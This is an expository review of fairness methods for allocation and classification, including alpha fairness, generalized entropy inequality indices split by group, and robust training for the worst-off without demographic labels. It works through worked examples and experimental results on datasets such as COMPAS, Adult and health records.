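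A planner can also lose fairness by choosing too small an α. Bertsimas and colleagues measure this by the worst-off person's utility, as a fraction of the most that a planner could guarantee to everyone. In the worst case, with n people, this fraction shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/\alpha}$, so a small α may guarantee the worst-off person very little when n is large. They suggest that managers use the two curves to pick α once, as a long-term policy, instead of arguing about it case by case.

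### Alpha fairness within groups and between them

Wang and Chen put group labels back in. Their measure first applies alpha fairness inside each group to get a score for the group, then applies it again to the scores. The second step needs positive numbers, so the score *h* of a group takes a different form depending on α:

$$h=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\displaystyle\sum u_i^{\,1-\alpha} & \text{for } 0\le\alpha<1,\\[2ex] \displaystyle\prod u_i & \text{for } \alpha=1,\\[1ex] \dfrac{\alpha-1}{\sum u_i^{\,1-\alpha}} & \text{for } \alpha>1.\end{cases}$$

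At two values of α above zero, 1 and 2, the labels make no difference. At α = 1, a group's score is the product of its members' utilities, and the second step adds up the logarithms of these scores. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the result is the sum of log *u* over the whole population, which is the individual measure. At α = 2, a group's score *h* is 1 divided by the sum of 1/*u* over its members. The second step adds up −1/*h*, which is minus that sum for each group, so the result is again the individual measure.

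At other values, who gets what depends on where the designer draws the lines. Suppose five people have identical costs and benefits, and the designer puts one of them in a group alone and the other four together. The individual measure gives each person 20% of the budget at every α above 0. The two-level measure gives these shares:

| α | The lone person | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 15% |
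| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 17% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 16% | 21% |

At α = 0.5, the lone person gets about 2.5 times as much as each of the others, because the second step takes the square root of each group's score, so a larger group's score counts for less per member. At α = 3, the second step squares each group's total penalty for low utilities, which favours the larger group, and each of the four gets about 1.3 times the lone person's share. Redrawing the groups as two and three people would also change the shares. At α = 0.5, each member of the pair would get 23%, so someone who moved from the group of four into the pair would get 50% more even though their needs hadn't changed.

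The formula also gives an odd result at α = 1, where the lone person gets 20%, compared with almost 50% at 0.99 or 1.01. A planner adjusting α gradually would not expect such a jump, and the individual measure doesn't have one.

Group size explains these results, so groups of equal size are a better test of whether the labels help. Suppose everyone in one group has a return of 4, and everyone in an equally large group has a return of 1. The labels reduce the ratio of average utilities from 16 to 6.3 at α = 0.5 and from 1.59 to 1.32 at α = 3, but increase it from 2.5 to 3.0 at α = 1.5. In this case, a planner could divide the budget exactly as the two-level measure does, without labels, by using the individual measure with α = 0.75 instead of 0.5, 5 instead of 3, and 1.25 instead of 1.5.

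So including group labels in the objective doesn't guarantee a smaller gap between those groups. It does change how the budget is distributed, whereas splitting an inequality index by group only describes an existing distribution.

### An experiment with health records

Wang and Chen tested their method on the records of 48,784 patients, 11.4% of them Black, from an earlier study of racial bias in a healthcare algorithm. The method had to divide one care resource among 5,000 patients at a time, with a budget of 30% of what it would cost to give every patient one unit.

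The records don't show how much each patient would gain from care, so the researchers constructed a benefit score, scaled from 2 to 101. Half of it came from the patient's number of chronic conditions and half from the medical costs that care might avoid. They based the cost of care on each patient's past spending, on a scale from 1 to 10. A model then predicted the benefit score from 147 other features, and the planner used the predictions to divide the budget.

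The main runs used α = 2, where group labels have no effect on the division. They are therefore a test of the population-wide criterion, although some versions still used race to train the prediction model. The researchers compared several training goals:

- accuracy alone
- low "regret", meaning that the final division loses little welfare compared with one based on the true benefits
- combinations that add a penalty if predictions are less accurate for one racial group than the other

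The results below are for the largest of three prediction models, averaged over five runs. The error gap is the difference in mean squared error between Black and non-Black patients. It is twice the disparity figure in the paper.

| Training goal | Race used in training | Regret | Mean squared error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | 13.9% | 119 | 42 |
| Accuracy and equal errors | Yes | 14.2% | 123 | 41 |
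| Regret | No | 12.9% | 270 | 142 |
| Regret and accuracy | No | 12.9% | 130 | 55 |
| Regret and equal errors | Yes | 12.9% | 145 | 54 |
| All three | Yes | 13.0% | 127 | 51 |

Training for regret alone divided the budget well but left a large error gap. Adding the penalty for unequal errors cut the gap from 142 to 54 without increasing regret. Adding accuracy to the training objective instead, which requires no racial labels, cut the gap to 55. In this experiment, then, using the labels had almost no benefit beyond what better predictions achieved.

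That may not be true in general. In a second experiment with three resources and simulated people, the researchers made the groups differ. With a fairly strong imbalance, adding accuracy to the regret goal reduced the disparity in errors from 0.176 to 0.150, while adding the penalty reduced it to 0.102. Labels seem to help more when the groups are less alike, though the results varied considerably between runs.

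Equal errors don't guarantee equal outcomes, and Wang and Chen don't report the average utility of Black and non-Black patients. The general limit is also too loose to help much. On the scales they chose, returns could range from 0.2 to 101, a factor of 505, so at α = 2 the limit on the ratio between two groups could be as high as 22. The two racial groups are probably much closer than that.

The constructed benefits could also be biased. If one group had received less care than equally ill patients in the other, its lower spending would make its members look cheaper to treat, which would raise their estimated return. It might also make their avoidable costs look smaller, which would lower that return. The criterion cannot detect either error.

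### What prediction errors do to the division

A planner who predicts a benefit of $\hat r$ for someone whose true benefit is *r* gives that person a utility proportional to

$$\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{\hat r}{r}\right)^{1/\alpha-1}.$$

The second factor is the effect of the error. If the model underestimates a group's benefits by a quarter, members of that group get 25% less at α = 0.5 than correctly assessed people with the same costs and benefits. At α = 1 the error has no effect. At α = 2 they get 15% more, because the planner is compensating them for a disadvantage that the model overstates. Wang and Chen describe a similar case, in which a policy meant to equalize benefits gives a disadvantaged group more than its true benefits justify.

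In their experiment, regret with the accuracy-trained model was 4.4% at α = 0.5, 1.3% at α = 1.5, 13.9% at α = 2 and about 4,000% at α = 4. They conclude that a larger α makes the division more sensitive to errors. The raw figures exaggerate this because the welfare scale changes with α. A more comparable measure is the budget cut that would do the same damage if predictions were perfect. That cut is about 16% at α = 0.5, 5% at α = 1.5, 12% at α = 2 and 34% at α = 4. It is smallest near α = 1, as the formula implies.

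Errors also weaken the limit on gaps between groups. If true returns differ by a factor of four, and predicted returns can be anywhere from half to double the true ones, the worst possible ratio between two groups is 4 whether α is 1, 2 or 10. To get the tighter limits in the first table, a planner needs considerably better predictions. At α = 1 the planner doesn't need to predict returns, since everyone gets the same amount of money.

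## Measuring inequality across everyone and splitting it by group

Alpha fairness helps a planner decide whom to select or how to divide a budget, but a bank that already has a classifier may only want to know how unfair it is and whether another would be fairer. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) proposes measuring unfairness with the indices economists use for income inequality. The method assigns each person a benefit from the classifier's decision and calculates how unequal the benefits are across the whole population. This calculation needs no group labels, but an auditor who has them can split the result into inequality between groups and inequality within them.

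### The benefit and the index

A person's benefit depends on what they received and what they deserved. If 1 stands for "selected" or "qualified" and 0 for the opposite, then

$$\text{benefit}=\text{decision}-\text{true label}+1.$$

Anyone the classifier classifies correctly has a benefit of 1. A qualified person it rejects has 0, and an unqualified person it selects has 2.

A group's average benefit is therefore 1 + *s* − *b*, where *s* is its selection rate and *b* its base rate. Two groups have the same average benefit when *s* − *b* is the same for both. This is not demographic parity, because their selection rates can still differ. In the mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, the bank could select 33% of experienced applicants and 10% of young ones. Those rates equal the base rates, so both groups have an average benefit of 1.

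For benefits $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean μ, the index is

$$I=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{x_i}{\mu}\right)^2-1\right].$$

The generalized entropy index of order 2 is the variance of the benefits divided by twice the squared mean. It is zero when everyone has the same benefit, and it stays the same if every benefit doubles. It is one of a family of generalized entropy measures, and its order is 2 because it squares the benefits.

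Moving benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one lowers the index, but at order 2 the worst off get no special priority. Moving 0.1 from someone with a benefit of 2 to someone with 1 lowers the index exactly as much as moving 0.1 from someone with 1 to someone with 0. Lower orders are more sensitive to differences at the bottom. At order 0, however, every benefit must be above zero, so a wrongful rejection can't be assigned a benefit of 0.

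For any division of the population into groups that don't overlap,

$$I=\underbrace{\frac12\sum_g p_g\left[\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2-1\right]}_{\text{between groups}}+\underbrace{\sum_g p_g\left(\frac{\mu_g}{\mu}\right)^2 I_g}_{\text{within groups}},$$

where $p_g$ is a group's share of the population, $\mu_g$ its average benefit and $I_g$ the index among its members. The between-group part is what the index would be if everyone had their group's average benefit. The formula works because the average squared benefit in a group is its squared mean plus its variance.

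The Gini coefficient, probably the best-known inequality measure, does not split this way. The standard deviation divided by the mean does not split cleanly either, even though it ranks outcomes in the same order as *I*. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) attributes this partly to its square root.

### Ten people and two classifiers

Speicher and colleagues illustrate the index with ten people in three groups. The table lists each person's benefit under two classifiers.

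| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified? | yes, no | no, yes, no, no | yes, no, yes, yes |
| Benefits, classifier 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Average, classifier 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Benefits, classifier 2 | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| Average, classifier 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under classifier 1, the mean benefit is 1 and the average squared benefit is 1.4, so the index is (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2. If everyone had their group's average instead, the average square would be 1.05, which gives a between-group part of 0.025. The other 0.175 is within groups: 0.1375 comes from group 2, 0.0375 from group 3 and nothing from group 1. (The paper's diagram of this split swaps the 0s and the 2s, which doesn't change the totals.)

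Classifier 2 has exact parity in average benefit, so its between-group part is zero. But its total inequality is 0.3, higher than classifier 1's, because it makes six mistakes and classifier 1 makes four. It gets both people in group 1 wrong, rejecting one who deserved to be selected and selecting one who didn't, and these errors cancel out in the group's average. An auditor who looked only at group averages would prefer classifier 2, even though it treats individuals worse.

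Speicher and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose a designer finds the classifier with the lowest total inequality among those that meet some accuracy requirement, then searches the same set for the one with the lowest between-group inequality. If the second classifier has less between-group inequality than the first, its within-group inequality must be higher by more than that reduction. Otherwise its total would be no higher than the minimum, and the first search would have found it.

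### What a low total guarantees

Neither part of the index can be negative, so the between-group part can't exceed the total. This holds for every way of dividing the population into groups, including those for which nobody has labels. Capping the total therefore limits the gap between groups in every case, though the limit may be loose.

Suppose a group with share *p* has an average benefit of (1 + *d*)μ. Everyone else must then average (1 − *pd*/(1 − *p*))μ. Putting these two averages into the formula gives a between-group part of

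$$\frac12\left[p\,d^2+\frac{p^2d^2}{1-p}\right]=\frac{p\,d^2}{2(1-p)}.$$

Since this can't exceed *I*,

$$|d|\le\sqrt{\frac{2I(1-p)}{p}}.$$

| Group's share of the population | Index needed to limit the gap to 10% | Largest shortfall if *I* = 0.01 | Largest shortfall if *I* = 0.145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005 | 14% | 54% |
| 20% | 0.00125 | 28% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.00026 | 62% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.00005 | 100% | 100% |

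The last column uses the index of a real classifier that Speicher and colleagues trained. A classifier with the same index could wrongly reject every member of a group making up 22% of the population, if it were right about everyone else.

An index of 0.00026 is very hard to reach. If undeserved selections and undeserved rejections are equally common, the mean benefit is 1 and the index is half the error rate, so the classifier could make only about one mistake in 1,900 decisions. For comparison, *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) reports an order-1 index of 0.31 for income inequality in the United States, and only about one in twenty of the world's economies is below 0.13.

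The limit loosens more slowly than the size-weighted rule of Kearns and colleagues. For small groups it grows with the square root of 1/*p*, so a group 100 times smaller gets a limit about 10 times looser, compared with 100 times under their rule. A group reaches the limit only if all its members have the same benefit and everyone outside it shares a different one. Most real groups are more mixed and will be closer to the mean, but an auditor needs group labels to find out how much closer.

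Dividing the groups more finely never lowers the between-group part. If an auditor splits women into Black women and white women, the total stays the same, and any difference between those two averages moves from the within-group part to the between-group part. In the fairness gerrymandering example from Kearns and colleagues, with a benefit of 1 for selection and 0 for rejection, the between-group part is 0 when people are grouped by race or sex alone and 0.5 when they are grouped by both. That 0.5 is the total, because everyone within each of the four groups gets the same outcome. When each person is a separate group, the between-group part always equals the total.

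### The Adult and COMPAS experiments

In 2018, Speicher and colleagues applied the index to two datasets that fairness researchers often use. The Adult dataset covers 44,434 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The other covers 5,786 defendants from the COMPAS dispute, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. A prediction that someone won't reoffend counts as selection.

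On the COMPAS data, three standard types of classifier had similar results:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66% | 0.145 |
| Support vector machine | 67% | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 65% | 0.134 |

The researchers then moved the cut-off from selecting everyone to selecting nobody. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the index peaked near 0.6, while the part of it that measures inequality between groups defined by race and sex never got much above 0.01. They conclude that methods aimed only at group gaps may address a small fraction of the unfairness.

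Even a small fraction of the index can reflect a serious gap between groups. If two groups of equal size had a between-group part of 0.01, one would average 14% above the mean and the other 14% below it, so the ratio of their averages would be 0.75, below the four-fifths mark. For several attributes, the random forest had a clearly smaller between-group share than the other two classifiers, although its total was similar. The total therefore seems a poor guide to which classifier has the smallest group gaps.

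In another test, the researchers used an existing method to narrow the gap between white and non-white defendants in false negative rates, the share of people who wouldn't reoffend but whom the classifier labels as likely to. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and total inequality also rose over part of the range.

Neither dataset tests the limit where it is weakest. The researchers removed racial categories that made up less than 1% of the Adult data.

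In the cut-off experiment, inequality kept rising for all three classifiers as they rejected more people, so the fairest policy by this measure was to select everyone. If a court released all the COMPAS defendants, the roughly 55% who did not reoffend would have a benefit of 1 and the other 45% a benefit of 2. The index would then be 0.059, less than half the value for any of the trained classifiers.

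The young mortgage applicants are a more extreme case, since only 10% would repay. If the bank can't tell which ones, rejecting them all is right 90% of the time but gives an index of 0.056, compared with 0.012 for lending to them all, which is right only 10% of the time. Speicher and colleagues proved that whenever fewer than half of an indistinguishable set of people are qualified, rejecting them all is more accurate but gives a higher index than accepting them all. The index leaves out the bank's losses and, in the COMPAS case, the victims of further crimes, so a designer has to account for these with a separate constraint.

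### Whether lowering the total narrows group gaps

Speicher and colleagues used the index mainly to measure classifiers. Jin, Gim and colleagues (2022), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, trained classifiers with a cap on the index. Tightening the cap lowered total inequality, as intended, but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

With an order-1 index, tightening the cap moved the between-group part in opposite directions on the Adult and COMPAS data. The tighter cap widened the gap in false negative rates between men and women on Adult but narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants on COMPAS. The between-group part was very small compared with the total, so it could still rise considerably under a cap that a real classifier could meet. Jin and colleagues conclude that controlling the index has no specific effect on equalized odds.

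Evidence from Twitter is more encouraging. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) studied the likes and retweets that 174,600 American users received in 2021. For each day, they measured inequality across all users, without using group labels, by calculating the Gini coefficient and the share that went to the top 1%. They compared these figures with the gaps between groups' average engagement.

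The two tended to rise and fall together, with a rank correlation of up to 0.61 for single attributes such as race or age and up to 0.78 for pairs of attributes. The correlation was weaker when the researchers looked only at the ratio between the worst-off and best-off groups, and they found no significant correlation for political views alone.

Part of this may be mechanical, because one viral post raises both inequality across all users and the average of its author's group, especially if the group is small. That would fit the stronger correlation for pairs of attributes. The study is also correlational, so it doesn't establish that reducing overall inequality would narrow the gaps. Ghosh and colleagues give a six-person example in which people pass some of their engagement to worse-off members of their own group. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.25 to 0.21, but the gap between the groups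 doesn't change.

### Recent audits

Researchers still use indices like these, mostly to audit models. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 models that outline brain tumours on scans. It measured how accurately each model outlined the tumours of 576 patients, then applied seven inequality indices, including generalized entropy, to the patients' results. Newer and more accurate models tended to perform more equally across patients, and one model ranked first on both accuracy and equality, but no model came with a guarantee of fairness.

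Ruffle and colleagues used clinical and demographic data to identify which patients had the worst results, since the rankings did not show this. Outlines were markedly less accurate for patients who had only had a biopsy than for those whose tumours had been fully removed, while differences by sex were small. Differences between patients explained more of the variation than the choice of model.

*PAFO* (2026) audits models that predict which AI responses each user will prefer. It reports the Gini coefficient of accuracy across users, and the standard deviation of accuracy divided by the mean. Squaring that ratio and halving it gives the generalized entropy index of order 2, which an auditor could split by group. *GF-Score* (2026) uses inequality measures to compare how well image classifiers withstand tampering across categories of image, not people.

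Amazon Web Services has also offered companies the original version, in a tool now closed to new customers. The tool, documented in *Generalized entropy (GE)*, uses the same benefit values and the same order as Speicher and colleagues. The documentation lists the index's range as 0 to 0.5, but rejecting everyone when 55% are qualified gives 0.61.

### The moral judgement in the benefit values

Before calculating inequality, someone has to decide what counts as a benefit. Speicher and colleagues treat this as a strength, because different benefit values can represent different ideas of fairness. But the choice can also determine the result. The table applies three definitions of benefit to the ten people above.

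| A person benefits from | Classifier 1: total | Classifier 1: between groups | Classifier 2: total | Classifier 2: between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting at least what they deserve (0, 1 or 2) | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Being selected (0 or 1) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| A correct decision (0 or 1) | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.125 |

Classifier 2 has smaller group gaps under the first definition and larger ones under the second, and the classifiers tie under the third. When the benefit is being selected, total inequality depends only on how many people the classifier selects. A bank with a fixed number of loans can't lower it by choosing different applicants, so capping total inequality does nothing to narrow group gaps.

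The desert-based definition also treats the true label as what a person deserves. In the Adult data, that label is whether someone earned more than $50,000. A woman whose employer underpaid her "deserves" a low prediction, so if a classifier makes one, she gets the full benefit of a correct decision and the index counts her as fairly treated.

Even people who agree on how to rank the outcomes may disagree on the values to assign them. In some tests, Jin and colleagues used benefits of 5, 10 and 15 instead of 0, 1 and 2. If undeserved selections and rejections are equally common, this cuts the order-2 index to a quarter without changing any decisions. Alpha fairness similarly depends on where zero utility is set. If a regulator capped the index without fixing the benefit values, companies could easily comply by changing those values instead of their decisions.

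In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) set the benefit of an undeserved selection at 1.5 in their COMPAS tests, although two of them had helped to propose the value of 2. They also object to judging a classifier by inequality alone. Suppose one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model scores better on an inequality index, although the second gives four people more and the fifth only 0.02 less. A cap on inequality therefore guarantees nobody a minimum benefit, since a designer can meet it by lowering the benefits of people who have more.

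Heidari and colleagues instead require a minimum level of social welfare, measured with alpha fairness functions where α is between 0 and 1. When two outcomes have the same average benefit, these welfare measures rank them exactly as a matching inequality index would. When the averages differ, they can favour the outcome with more total benefit. On the COMPAS data, raising the required level of welfare steadily narrowed the gaps in error rates between racial groups, but the gap in false negative rates disappeared only when the classifier no longer rejected any qualified people.

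## Training for the worst-off users without group labels

A requirement on total welfare or total inequality does not determine who ends up worst off. A developer can instead train a model to do as well as possible for the people it serves worst, without knowing which group they belong to.

Developers normally train a model to minimize its average loss, where a person's loss measures how wrong the model is about them. A group that makes up 5% of users has only a 5% weight in that average, so the average can be low even when the model serves the group badly. In 2018, for example, the best speech recognizers were accurate overall but made many more errors with minority accents. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that such a gap can grow over time and proposed a way to limit it without group labels.

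### How a minority can shrink round by round

Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that its developer keeps retraining on data from its own users. After each round some users leave, and people with higher losses are more likely to go. New users join at a steady rate. For each group,

$$\text{next round's users}=\text{this round's users}\times\text{share who stay}+\text{new users}.$$

In one of their examples, a model must predict a single number for everyone in two equally large groups. The right answer is 1 for group A and −1 for group B. Each person's loss ℓ is the squared error, and they keep using the model with probability $e^{-\ell}$. The prediction with the lowest average loss is 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1.

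Suppose the model starts out perfectly fair, and chance then raises group A's share to 51%. The prediction with the lowest average loss is now 0.02, so the loss falls to 0.96 in group A and rises to 1.04 in group B. About 38% of group A and 35% of group B stay. In the next round, group A's share is 51.1%, even though the same number of new people joined each group. Although the developer never changes the training rule, the imbalance grows by about 10% per round at first and continues to grow until the prediction is close to 1 and people in group B have a loss of nearly 4.

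The researchers also simulated a classifier for two groups that need different rules. The best simple rule for one group is right only half the time for the other, but a compromise rule serves both well. Ordinary training found the compromise at first, but on most runs one group's accuracy dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds. New members kept joining that group, but its share of the data shrank. For example, if each round 1,000 people join each group, and 1% of one group and half of the other leave, the groups level off at 100,000 and 2,000 users.

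### Training against the worst reweighting

The proposed remedy is *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO). Imagine an opponent who can make some people in the data count for more and others for less, with weights that average 1. The developer trains the model to have the lowest possible loss under the worst weights the opponent could choose. To keep the opponent within bounds, the developer sets a radius *r* and requires that

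$$\text{average of }(\text{weight}-1)^2\le r.$$

Suppose one model gives 800 users a loss of 0.1 and the other 200 a loss of 0.9, while a second model gives all 1,000 users a loss of 0.3. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower, at 0.26 compared with 0.3. But if the opponent can put all the weight on the 200 users, the first model's loss rises to 0.9 while the second's is still 0.3, so DRO selects the second.

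To put all the weight on a group with share *p*, the opponent gives each member a weight of 1/*p* and everyone else zero. If the radius allows this, the worst weighted loss can't be lower than the group's own average loss. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a radius of (1/*p* − 1)² is enough, so for *p* up to one half,

$$\text{average loss of any group with share }p\text{ or more}\;\le\;\text{worst weighted loss at }r=\left(\frac1p-1\right)^2.$$

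This guarantees a minimum standard for every sufficiently large subgroup, including those nobody has thought of. It doesn't guarantee parity, because other groups can have much lower losses. The developer can't choose the standard in advance, because it depends on how low training can bring the worst weighted loss.

The radius in the paper is larger than it needs to be. When the opponent puts all the weight on a group, the average of (weight − 1)² is

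$$p\left(\frac1p-1\right)^2+(1-p)=\frac1p-1,$$

so a radius of 1/*p* − 1 already covers the group. The paper's short proof instead replaces every term in the average with the largest one.

| Smallest group to protect | Radius in the paper | Radius that is just enough | Smallest group that the paper's radius covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20% | 16 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 1% | 9,801 | 99 | 0.01% |

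A developer who wants to protect groups of 1% and uses the paper's radius is therefore also training for groups that make up about one in 10,000 people. This gives more influence to a few unusual or mislabelled cases. If the radius is large enough for all the weight to fall on one person, DRO depends only on the outcome for the worst-off individual, as alpha fairness does at infinite α.

The problem has a simpler equivalent form, called its dual, that spares the developer from searching through all the possible weights. The opponent gives zero weight to everyone whose loss is below a certain threshold and gives everyone else a weight proportional to how far their loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, a person with a loss of 0.4 gets no weight, and a person with a loss of 0.9 gets four times the weight of someone with a loss of 0.6. In practice, the developer picks a threshold and trains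 the model to reduce the average squared excess.

The effect can be large. In another of the paper's examples, 90% of users are near −1, 10% are near 1, and the loss is the distance from the prediction. Ordinary training predicts about −1, as it would if the minority were absent. DRO predicts close to 0, about equally far from both groups.

DRO also stopped the minority from shrinking in the simulated classification task. With a radius meant for groups of 20%, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and was 75% even for a minority of 1%. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if every group's loss stays low enough in each round, no group's share will fall below *p*. The loss required depends on how users react to errors, so the condition is hard to check for a real service.

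### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO with people by building autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets. An earlier study had sorted the tweets into African-American English and Standard American English by estimating the writers' demographics. Hashimoto's team created five training mixes, in which African-American English made up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the tweets. They trained two systems on each mix, one with ordinary training and one with DRO.

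Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then used one of these ten systems to retype ten new tweets in one of the two dialects. Each combination of system and dialect had 50 participants, for a total of 1,000 responses. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the system's suggestions in their own writing.

The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of training. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. If 1,000 people join per round, a service that keeps 70% of its users levels off at about 3,300 users, while one that keeps 85% levels off at about 6,700, about twice as many.

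The evidence about user satisfaction is limited. The workers were assigned a dialect and may not have spoken it. The researchers didn't observe real users leaving or returning, because running the service for many rounds would have cost too much. The satisfaction score came from a question about how happy workers were with the paid task, although a separate question covered the suggestions. Under DRO, the minority was more satisfied than the majority, which the method doesn't aim for. Based on the workers' comments, the researchers think this happened because people valued help with slang more than help with common words.

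### When errors pass for a minority

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) still requires someone to choose the size of the smallest group to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues also acknowledge that DRO can't tell a badly served minority from bad data, since both have high losses. An attacker could create a false minority.

For yes-or-no decisions, the guarantee can be empty. Suppose a bank wants to protect groups that make up 20% of applicants and uses the paper's radius of 16, which covers any group of at least 5.9%. If its model is wrong about 10% of applicants, those applicants are themselves a covered group with an error rate of 100%, so the guarantee is only that no group's error rate exceeds 100%. With the smaller radius of 4 and an overall error rate of 5%, the guaranteed limit would be 49%. Simple arithmetic gives a lower limit of 25%, which is the error rate a group of 20% would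 have if every error fell on it.

DRO can thus end up protecting a "group" made up of misclassified people, which Kearns and colleagues wanted to exclude. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from the groups known to suffer discrimination. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) similarly objects that many of the reweightings DRO guards against have nothing to do with demographics, so DRO's bound reveals little about how a model would perform if only the mix of demographic groups changed.

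A low loss also doesn't guarantee a favourable decision. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would have no loss for anyone, but a bank using it would still lend less often to groups with lower repayment rates.

### Adversarial reweighting

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) tried to keep the opponent from giving extra weight to noisy data. Their opponent is a second model that must calculate each person's weight from their recorded features and outcome, using a simple linear formula in their tests. If the main model is often wrong about people in certain postcodes who repaid their loans, the opponent can raise those people's weights, but it can't easily single out mislabelled cases scattered at random.

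The two models take turns. The opponent raises the weights where the main model makes errors, and the main model then adjusts to reduce the weighted loss. Everyone keeps a weight of at least 1, so the well-served majority always contributes to the loss, whereas DRO can give it no weight.

The researchers removed race and sex from the training and tuning data and used them only to evaluate the results. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the AUC of the worst-served group in data on income (Adult), law school admission (LSAC) and reoffending (COMPAS).

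| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO | DRO tuned for overall AUC | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting helped the worst-served group a little on two datasets and not on the third. The smallest group in Adult gained the most, with its AUC rising from 0.875 to 0.942. DRO mostly made things worse, probably because it was fitting noise. When Lahoti and colleagues corrupted the Adult labels, DRO with a minimum group size of 20% did about as well as adversarial reweighting until more than 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, DRO's performance fell substantially.

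These gains didn't reliably narrow the gaps. The gap between the overall AUC and the worst-served group's AUC fell from 3.1 to 2.6 points on Adult, but rose from 2.3 to 2.5 on LSAC and from 7.4 to 8.5 on COMPAS. On LSAC everyone gained, but the worst-served group gained slightly less.

Lahoti and colleagues compared adversarial reweighting with a method that uses group labels to equalize false positive rates. The label-based method brought those rates closer together, but the AUC of the worst-served group fell to 0.835 on Adult and 0.645 on COMPAS, both below ordinary training. On LSAC, that group's AUC rose to 0.805, higher than with adversarial reweighting.

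The method failed on COMPAS, and anyone who wants to use it elsewhere needs to know why. The *Meta Review* (2020) from NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, called a clear explanation critically important. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the COMPAS labels are noisy and that race is hard to identify from the other data. A simple model could predict race from the features and outcomes with 94% accuracy on LSAC and 90% on Adult, but only 61% on COMPAS. These figures don't show how much better the predictions were than always guessing the largest group. The researchers don't claim that their method helps a group if the remaining data contain no trace of it.

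Adversarial reweighting depends on the same correlations that let Amsterdam's model treat nationalities differently without using nationality as an input. These correlations can introduce bias, but they also help the adversarial model identify the people that bias affects.

### Making everyone's loss more alike

In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues aimed more directly at parity. If everyone had the same loss, every group would have the same average loss, so their method, VFair, reduces the variance of individual losses while trying to keep the average loss as low as under ordinary training. It needs neither group labels nor a minimum group size.

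Like the inequality index of Speicher and colleagues, this limits the gap for every group, but only loosely for small ones. A group that makes up 5% of the population can differ from the average by up to about 4.4 standard deviations.

The researchers compared how well the methods predicted a yes-or-no outcome, with each prediction a number between 0 and 1. They used sex and race only to evaluate the methods. The table gives squared errors multiplied by 100.

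| Dataset | Method | Average error | Worst group's error | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | Ordinary training | 12.88 | 19.75 | 7.33 |
| | DRO | 24.85 | 24.98 | 0.14 |
| | Adversarial reweighting | 12.86 | 19.72 | 7.33 |
| | VFair | 12.95 | 19.08 | 6.63 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary training | 23.08 | 24.49 | 2.50 |
| | DRO | 24.97 | 25.05 | 0.12 |
| | Adversarial reweighting | 22.73 | 24.26 | 2.92 |
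| | VFair | 23.15 | 23.83 | 0.93 |

VFair narrowed the gap between groups by about 10% on Law School and 63% on COMPAS, with almost no change in average error. This is the clearest evidence that a method without group labels can narrow gaps between real demographic groups. On crime data divided into 16 groups, some of them tiny, the gap narrowed by only about 2%.

DRO has by far the smallest gaps in the table, but only because it predicts about 0.5 for everyone. If a model predicts 0.7, people whose true outcome is 1 have a squared error of 0.09, and people whose outcome is 0 have an error of 0.49. The opponent then puts its weight on the people whose outcome is 0. Predicting 0.5 gives everyone an error of 0.25, so the opponent can't increase the loss by shifting weight. The worst-off group is worse off than under ordinary training, so the smaller gaps come from levelling down, and an auditor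 who checked only the gap would choose the least useful model.

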